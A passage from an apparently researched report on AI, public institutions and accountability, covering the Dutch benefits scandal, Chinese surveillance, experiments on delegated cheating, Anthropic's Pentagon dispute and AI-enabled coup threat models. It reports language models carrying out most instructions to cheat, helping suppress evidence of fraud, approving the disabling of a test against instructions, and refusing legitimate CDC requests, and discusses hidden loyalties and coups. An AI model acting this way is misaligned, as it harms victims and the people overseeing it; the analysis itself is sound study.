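The tax authority wanted the courts to confirm its approach, and they did. In 2013 the Council of State ruled that a parent who had only just paid contributions for 2008 and 2009 had paid too late, and that the benefit for both years could be set to zero. Other parents lost because their contract with a childminder did not state the hourly price. Judges accepted tiny rounding differences but held that the law left no room to weigh whether a repayment was proportionate. At least 46 later rulings cite the best-known judgment of this kind, from June 2016, and the courts' position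 also bound parents who never went to court.

These rulings made it harder for ministers to relent. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After the court upheld full repayment that December, his officials told him that he had no other legal option, and he gave way. In late 2014 tax officials themselves proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was in charge of childcare policy, did not want a change, and ministers never received a proposal to amend the law.

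On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and allowed proportionate repayments, although the law had not changed. The government ended the rule that December. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the 2020 committee concluded that the courts had applied the legislation more ruthlessly than its text required, and the Council of State apologised to parents in 2021. The Council's earlier rulings had given the agency a reason to repeat the mistakes that appeals are supposed to correct.

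### Investigating parents as a group

In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a gang that had used Bulgarians and false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The tax authority responded by forming a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch the organisers of such schemes. Childcare agencies were among its main targets. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits service often stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without first assessing each parent.

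Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach, assuming without supporting figures that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. In the case called CAF 11, which involved 287 parents, the service carried on even after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. A separate project at the social affairs ministry aimed to close poor-quality childminding agencies by stopping benefits to parents with faulty paperwork, which would cut off the agencies' income.

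The service also had a financial reason to keep looking for fraud. Under an arrangement that ran from 2013 to 2019, it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover the same sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. The 2024 inquiry concluded that such arrangements gave agencies an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

The service used nationality in these investigations separately from the risk model. In January 2014 it had a tip about false tax deductions for 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. It responded by looking up everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Its analysts found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later it looked up 363 Bulgarian applicants and classed 246 of them as risky. The data protection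 authority judged both searches discriminatory and could not work out why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands.

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The tax authority refused such plans to anyone it suspected of intent or gross negligence and required them to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for Sara would be €450 a month. Those who fell behind could lose their car or their home.

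Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. In a random check, 94% of the labels did not meet present-day criteria, often because staff had recorded no proper reason. A 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. Sara and Tom would both have been over this limit. It is unknown whether the tax authority adopted the proposal.

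### The risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits service ran a model every month on new and changed applications for childcare and housing benefit. It had trained the model on past correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with the past ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Employees checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and made every decision themselves, though they could not see why the model had picked an application. New applicants received no money until the check was over.

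One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and non-Dutch applicants received a higher risk score. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the data protection authority could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The data protection authority called it discriminatory, because entitlement depends on living legally in the Netherlands and the tax authority could have tested for that instead. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions.

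Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the service used to estimate how long they had been in the country. The junior finance minister told parliament in a letter that this indicator can also be linked to nationality (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Deleting the first indicator had therefore not stopped the model from using information linked to nationality. The minister also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected.

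According to an official analysis, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the risk classification model selected 20,022 people for checks on childcare benefit and almost 60,000 for checks on housing benefit from 2014 to 2019. In the childcare cases, staff stopped the benefit in 39%, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. In about two-thirds of the cases in which they stopped it, they had sent no reminder. By the time of the analysis, the government had recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 as victims of the affair.

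The model's scores also reached the staff who helped decide whether to open the group investigations, although the finance ministry had told parliament in December 2021 that these staff did not receive them. The tax authority says it used the scores to add information to existing tips, not to choose cases.

### How it came to light, and what followed

In March 2017 a specialist inside the benefits service told its managers that the service had made errors in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. The managers decided against compensation. That August the Dutch National Ombudsman published a critical report on the case. A month later the government told parliament that it had no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister at the time, later called this answer "idiotic". Ministers continued to treat CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019, when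 questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL forced the tax authority to re-examine its reasons for suspecting the parents.

The government resigned about a month after the 2020 report, two months before an election that was already due. Mark Rutte, prime minister since 2010, won that election and stayed in office until 2024. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for the unlawful use of nationality data. It added a €3.7 million fine in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and both fines moved money from one part of the state to another.

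Compensation has been slow. By Christmas 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had been paid. A year later the government promised at least €30,000 to each family affected by the wider affair (DutchNews, 2021). Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The flat payment was only a first step for families with larger losses, whose claims need individual assessment.

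The most serious accusation is that the affair led to children being taken from their parents. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) states that hundreds of children were removed from their homes "as a result". Official counts of victims' children placed in care have since passed 1,600, but these counts do not show whether the affair caused the placements. Government statisticians found that affected families were more likely than other families receiving childcare benefit to face child protection measures even before the tax authority pursued them. When the statisticians compared affected families with families in similar circumstances, they found no sign that the affair had raised the likelihood further.

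An average like this can hide families in which debt did contribute to a child's removal. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the second inquiry, were still trying to get their children back in 2024. A commission later studied the experiences of children placed in care, and in *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands accepts that the benefits scandal and the care orders each caused them distress. This claim is better supported than the one in the newspapers because it does not depend on the scandal having caused the care orders.

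### How much a fairer model would have changed

Removing nationality from the model would probably have changed few of its selections. According to the 2022 letter, the people the model selected differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, so most would have stayed in the highest-risk group even if they had scored differently on one. Staff checked the highest scores each month, so someone else would have taken the place of anyone who dropped out, and would then have faced the same rule.

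Selection by the model does not seem to have led to harsher treatment either. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service, compared cases picked by the model with cases picked in other ways. For childcare benefit, the comparison group came from a simpler method that targeted people with large benefits. When parents did not answer a request for documents, or answered incompletely, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases picked by the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Staff did more often mark people picked by the model for special handling in future, though this rarely led to another check. The service's own employees examined the files, using a method that two professors validated. The employees did not judge whether the model should have picked anyone.

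The model also selected only a small share of the people who suffered most. Staff applied the label of intent or gross negligence to about 2,500 people the model had selected, roughly 7% to 10% of everyone who received that label.

A calculation shows why the rule mattered more. Suppose staff check 1,000 families like Sara's, and every family with an error has paid €100 too little. The first row uses an error rate of 60%, close to the share of real childcare cases in which staff cut or stopped the benefit.

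| Model | Families with an error | Total repaid, all-or-nothing rule | Total repaid, proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | €6,480,000 | €54,000 |
| Equally accurate and blind to nationality | 600 | €6,480,000 | €54,000 |
| More accurate | 800 | €8,640,000 | €72,000 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the fairer model spreads the same losses over different families, and the more accurate model adds more than €2 million to the total. The argument about faithful AI predicts this pattern. Changing the rule cuts the repayments by more than 99% with any of the three models.

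A fair model would still have been worth having. Under the original model, people without Dutch nationality were more likely to have their payments delayed and their honesty questioned, and discrimination is wrong even when little money is at stake. But if the government had fixed only the model, it would have kept ruining families, although those families would have been more representative of the population.

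### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for a similar task, picking out applications for social assistance that needed closer investigation. Welfare officials believed they could prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and Trouw obtained several versions of the model, called Smart Check, and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

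According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the model learned from past cases and used 15 data points. An employee examined each application it flagged. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. It spent about €500,000 on the project.

In early tests the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city reweighted the past cases used in training, and the difference shrank. In 2023 it ran the model for three months on about 1,600 live applications. It then abandoned the model, which had this time wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often and had been no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

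The direction may have changed because the model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but in the pilot it was used on all applicants. A correction that balances errors in the first group may not balance them in the second. Removing sensitive characteristics does not prevent this, for the same reason that it failed in Ted's résumé screener.

Supporters of this approach can argue that the safeguards worked, because the city measured the bias, disclosed the model and stopped within months, whereas the national benefits service ran its model for more than six years. On this view, a later version might succeed with better data. The welfare recipients' council had opposed the model before the pilot, and critics take the result as evidence that careful engineering cannot fix a system built on suspicion of people who ask for help. The pilot alone can't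 settle this, because it tested one model in one city for three months.

Amsterdam's pilot shows that a model without bias, the first remedy most people would propose for the Dutch affair, is hard to build even for an operator that wants one. It is weaker evidence about how much harm such a model could have prevented, because it tested a way of choosing whom to investigate, not what should happen to people found with an error. Ending the pilot also left the choice of whom to investigate to caseworkers, who can be biased too and whose reasons are harder to examine than the model's 15 data points.

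## Surveillance, military use and AI that refuses orders

Unlike Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers can refuse an order they think is wrong. Rulers and managers have always depended on people who might refuse, leak documents or resign. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

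Human refusal is an unreliable check. Staff objections did not stop Robodebt, for example. But refusal needs no law or budget, and a ruler can't abolish it while the work requires people. AI that does whatever its operator asks could remove this check by replacing those people, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers the best data on what AI does for a state that wants more control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats such as planned boycotts, from a database built from news reports. It matches these with government purchasing records for about 28,000 contracts between security agencies, mostly police, and facial-recognition companies, and uses software registrations to track what those companies went on to develop. One contract, signed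 by a city police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

The researchers first compared police purchases within each prefecture (the level of government below a province) at times of more and less unrest. In the quarter after unrest was one standard deviation higher, police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI and about 0.4 more high-resolution cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest. Because a local boom might have increased both unrest and purchases, the researchers repeated the calculation using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict. The effect on purchases of facial-recognition AI was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

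Police buy the most AI where unrest is most common, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to coincide with unrest, and tested whether it had less effect where police already owned more AI. In a prefecture with average purchases, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run places being calmer.

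A smaller finding is the most relevant to refusal. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people and assigning more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. A patrol officer can recognise a neighbour in a crowd and keep quiet about it. Desk officers can still refuse to act on what the software finds, but a local police chief depends on fewer people.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm was also more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that spending on repression supports innovation, which in turn strengthens the regime.

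The effect on unrest is less certain than the effect on purchases. Two of the four estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level. The police also chose where to buy AI, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Chinese censors influence what the news reports, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models could read messages and write reports, so the data cover only the part of police work that involves watching people.

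### How often people and models agree to cheat

Purchasing records can't show how many officers would have refused an order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured refusal directly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, but the stakes in their experiments were a few cents.

Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and claiming ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it for them.

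| How the person reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could give vaguer instructions. Someone who writes a rule to report every one as a six has to state the lie, whereas someone using the dial leaves the details to the program. Managers often give similarly vague orders. naviHealth's target for nursing stays, for instance, included no instruction to refuse a patient who needed more care.

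In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. Another 975 people played the human agents and were paid to follow the instructions. The instructions for machines did not ask for more cheating than those for humans, but the two kinds of agent responded very differently. The four language models used as machine agents (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible.

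In a second version of the experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and paid 35% of the income they declared as tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong. Across the two versions, human agents complied with only 25% to 40% of such instructions.

The difference grows when an order needs several people. Suppose a fraud requires five employees to go along with it, and each independently has a 40% chance of doing so. The chance that all five comply is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. With five models that each independently comply 95% of the time, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If all five are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same choice, and the chance is closer to 95%.

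Refusing is harder in real organisations than in these experiments. People follow their colleagues, managers choose whom to ask, and an employee who refuses might lose their job, rather than the few cents at stake in an online experiment. On the other hand, people may be more willing to refuse when they can see the victim. So the experiments are good evidence that those four models were more obedient than people, but weak evidence about how often staff refuse at work.

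Köbis and colleagues then added warnings against cheating, either to the system's general instructions or to the end of the user's message. A reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" did little to stop the three newer models from cheating in the die task, though every warning reduced cheating by GPT-4, the oldest. The most effective warning was a ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's message. Someone has to write such a ban for each task, and an operator who wanted the cheating would leave it out.

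### Whether newer models refuse

The best models of 2026 refuse far more often. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of tests of resisting unsafe pressure from a teammate or reporting misconduct. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. The frontier models failed mostly because of their own judgment that breaking a rule was harmless. For example, Claude Opus three times approved a teammate's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests.

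The differences between models matter because an operator whose model refuses an order can switch to one that obeys. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models as agents for a company that wanted evidence of fraud and violence suppressed, and most of them helped. Amazon's Nova 2 and GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped in half the tests. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted, though OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 did not. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans.

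Models also refuse less reliably when a request looks like routine professional work. Eleven of the models in *TenetBench* (2026) mostly complied, usually without comment, when a request conflicted with a professional code of ethics. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 44% of 18 prompts about disinformation and censorship. In one case it declined to help profile or suppress dissidents, then described how a system could combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify protest organisers.

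Refusal can favour the authorities too. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They helped in 7.7% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The most helpful, Grok-4, also assisted with a third of requests to evade rules that deserved enforcement. It was more permissive overall, but no better at telling good rules from bad ones. A chatbot could therefore refuse to help a citizen get around an agency's unfair rules while the agency's own software follows its orders.

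### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the question of who may refuse became a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

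The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between the department and Anthropic arose. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued, much as Korinek and Balwit do, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

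The department held that a contractor should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

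Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the department then ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

The two restrictions were contract terms that Claude did not enforce. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or stop a forbidden use. In the version for national security customers, a monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out Claude's values, covers only its general-access models. The constitution's instruction to refuse to help concentrate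 power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, therefore did not govern the military versions.

The refusal therefore came from the people who ran a supplier. It resembled the resignation of a senior officer, who can be replaced, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers implied that Anthropic could be too. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two possible replacements, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

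### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

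In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Department of War had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk in its own systems and its contractors'.

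So the department may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though a court has found the broader campaign against Anthropic unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

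### Elected governments and private suppliers

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". People can accept this principle without supporting the current administration. A different supplier might object to defending an ally, and soldiers could discover mid-operation that a supplier had ruled out what they needed to do.

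The argument for Anthropic is that a company should be free to refuse to supply its product for uses it thinks will be abusive, or in which the product will fail and kill the wrong people. Its engineers may know better than the customer how the product can fail. Elected governments are also least accountable for abuses they keep secret, and mass surveillance is usually secret. The Chinese evidence somewhat supports the fear behind Anthropic's second restriction, though American police and intelligence agencies work under courts and a free press that China lacks.

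These principles conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei's statement of 26 February accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. If the department had simply ended the contract, it would have kept control of its operations, and Anthropic would have kept its limits. The problem is harder when other contractors build Claude into the systems they sell to the military. Ending one contract is then not enough, and the government has a better argument for a wider exclusion. That argument doesn't justify barring companies from working with Anthropic on unrelated civilian projects.

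Control by elected officials would protect the public better if the law were clear on both disputed uses. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit on surveillance if lawmakers didn't have AI in mind when they wrote the law. If Congress settled what the military may do, a supplier's private terms would matter much less.

### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that AI agents should obey the law even against their operators' wishes. They draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, so an accountant who falsifies the books on a manager's orders is still liable and has a reason to refuse. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design it to refuse illegal actions.

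The approach has an advantage over letting a supplier choose the limits, because legislatures make the law and courts interpret it. An agent that refuses to destroy evidence of a crime is not imposing its maker's politics. The approach would also have stopped much of the cheating in the tax experiment if the tax had been real.

The proposal would have helped much less where courts approved the harm, as with the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, or where officials hid legal advice against a scheme, as in Robodebt. It also would not have settled the dispute over Claude, because the department was asking only for lawful uses.

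*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further difficulties. Some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and the law may not forbid them. For instance, people often read a stranger's public posts, but reading everybody's posts every day is surveillance. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The judges in California and Washington took months to decide whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully, while an AI agent may have to decide whether an action is lawful within seconds.

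Law-following AI is therefore most useful against plain crimes. A ruler who can change the law, or appoint the judges, can get round it.

### AI-enabled coups

Seizing power is the clearest example of a crime that a ruler could order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the broad cooperation that coups have needed. They describe three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later relies on. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan and hack.

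The first route is a coup like the one in 1991, but with AI in place of the reluctant soldiers. This is a prediction, since no army can yet replace most of its people with AI. The lab results are of limited relevance because, although some models already refuse to help with serious crimes, others do not, and a coup planner could choose one that helps.

The second route makes a supplier's power look dangerous too. If a company can decide what military AI refuses, it may also be able to decide secretly whom that AI serves. The department cited this kind of fear when it said it could not trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models. Judge Lin found no evidence for it in Anthropic's case, and the government abandoned its claim that the company had backdoor access. But the risk applies to every supplier, including those that accept "all lawful uses", so a supplier's agreement to the department's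 terms is not evidence that its model is safe.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI to refuse to help anyone carry out a coup, and have outside experts check it for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, so that one person can't command all of those systems. A law-following rule alone would do little against the risk from exclusive access, because the people who have it might also control how the system is trained.

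### Accepting control and refusing orders

AI companies have written some of these ideas into published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that the company sets and subject to human oversight. Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal, Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training.

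There are good reasons to put control first. A model that resisted its operators whenever it judged them wrong would be dangerous if its judgment were bad, and the approved software change is a mild example of bad judgment. Refusals can be mistaken too. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the system.

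The more completely an AI system accepts control, the more useful it is to a coup planner. Separating refusal from resistance can reduce this conflict between keeping AI under control and preventing its misuse. A soldier who will not fire on protesters is refusing, while one who sabotages the regiment's vehicles is resisting. An AI system could be trained to decline unlawful orders openly without deceiving its operators, damaging their systems or preventing them from shutting it down. Microsoft's requirement to fail a task rather than break the rules and Anthropic's instruction to refuse illegitimate power grabs are both compatible with this approach.

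An operator whose AI refuses an order can install another model or retrain the AI until it complies. Removing a general takes longer, and the general can talk to journalists afterwards. AI refusal is therefore a strong check only if the operator doesn't control the training, and whoever does control it has some of the power that the check was supposed to limit. A legislature could divide that power by requiring agencies to publish what their AI systems will refuse and to report any change to a court or a parliamentary committee. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, so a record of refused orders could remain after the model is replaced.

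## AI used by regulators, courts, journalists and citizens

A record of refused orders protects people only if someone outside the organisation can read and act on it. Most outsiders who restrain firms and governments have far less money than the organisations they watch, so cheap AI could in principle help them more than it helps those organisations. So far it has helped most where a watchdog already had good data and the authority to use them.

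Checking a firm or state requires information about what it has done, the capacity to process that information, the legal power to act, and enough independence to use that power. In the earlier cases, Facebook's critics and Australia's Ombudsman at first lacked information, while Dutch judges thought they lacked the legal power to reduce a repayment. AI makes reading, sorting and drafting much cheaper, so it mainly adds processing capacity. It can uncover some new information in public records, but it gives nobody the right to see private ones.

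Suppose 1,000 firms break a rule in one year, and complaints and inspections bring 300 of them to an agency's attention. Its staff have time to read 60 files, and its lawyers can take 40 firms to court. If an AI system reads all 300 files, the agency can pick the 40 worst offenders from 300 instead of from 60. That may help a great deal, but the agency can still take only 40 firms to court, so 960 escape. If AI also helps firms break the rule, and 2,000 do so, 1,960 escape. The agency would need more lawyers, or a right to inspect firms nobody complains about, to do much better.

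### Regulators and their budgets

Swiss competition officials had the data they needed to look for a cartel among road builders in the canton of St Gallen, because the canton had kept records of the bids for its contracts. When firms rig a tender, they agree who will win, and the others submit higher bids for show. The losing bids therefore tend to be close together and well above the winner's. David Imhof, an economist at the Swiss Competition Commission, and his colleagues measured this pattern by dividing the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids.

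An honest tender might draw bids of 100, 108, 117 and 125 thousand francs. The gap between the two lowest bids is 8 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is 8.5, so their ratio is about 0.9. A rigged tender might draw bids of 110, 118, 119 and 120. The gap is again 8, but the standard deviation is only 1, so the ratio is 8.

The commission opened an investigation in 2013 after the screening, and in 2016 it fined eight companies about 5 million francs. Huber and Imhof (2019) trained a model on several such measures in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, and it classified 84% of tenders correctly. Firms that know about the screen could spread out their sham bids, though that would take more careful planning.

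*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department in India. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for dealing with them.

The US tax authority, the IRS, announced in September 2023 that it had used AI to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. Their assets averaged more than $10 billion. Software can choose targets quickly, but experienced staff have to carry out the audits, and the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Governments are more willing to pay for detection that protects their own money. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year.

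The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law across most industries, had a budget of about $426 million in the 2025 financial year. Meta, one of the companies it oversees, takes in that much in about 19 hours. The FTC's independence is also in question. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. A commission whose members the president can dismiss is a weaker check on firms he favours, though his supporters argue that an elected president should control every agency that enforces the law.

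Money alone would not solve every problem regulators face. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined four common proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Disclosure works only if an agency has the expertise to identify and verify the relevant facts, and audits work only if the auditors are independent of the company. Guha and colleagues also think reforming ordinary regulation may sometimes do more good than new rules for AI.

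### Complaints about banks and lenders

The best evidence that AI helps individuals against firms comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes them to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) ran a commercial AI detector on 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The share probably written by a language model rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 9.8%. Early adoption was fastest in areas where more people had limited English.

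After ChatGPT's release, companies gave money or other relief, such as a corrected record, in 49.3% of complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably human-written. Because people who use AI may differ from those who don't, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) also used local differences in internet access and English proficiency to isolate the tool's effect. In the version published in Nature Human Behaviour, they estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 8.9.

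That estimate assumes that, after accounting for income, education and employment, English proficiency and internet access affect relief only through AI use. The assumption would fail if banks treated customers with poor English worse for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore ran three online experiments with 1,010 Americans. Complaints did better after a model had improved their presentation without changing the facts. This supports the explanation, but the participants were not deciding how to spend a bank's money.

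Some of the gain may fade as more people use the tools, if a polished complaint succeeds partly by standing out. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which used a different detection method, estimates that the AI-assisted share of complaints was 17.7% by August 2024.

Companies have reason to take these complaints seriously because the CFPB publishes them and can investigate. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that CFPB-supervised banks lost uninsured deposits after consumers complained about the banks, and offered higher interest rates in response. Uninsured depositors can lose money if a bank fails, so they have reason to notice bad news about it.

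That pressure depends on the CFPB. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to cut the bureau's staff from about 1,700 to about 200, though lawsuits delayed the cuts, and Congress reduced the maximum funding it can draw by almost half. AI can make a complaint clearer, but banks have less reason to grant it if they are less afraid of the CFPB.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

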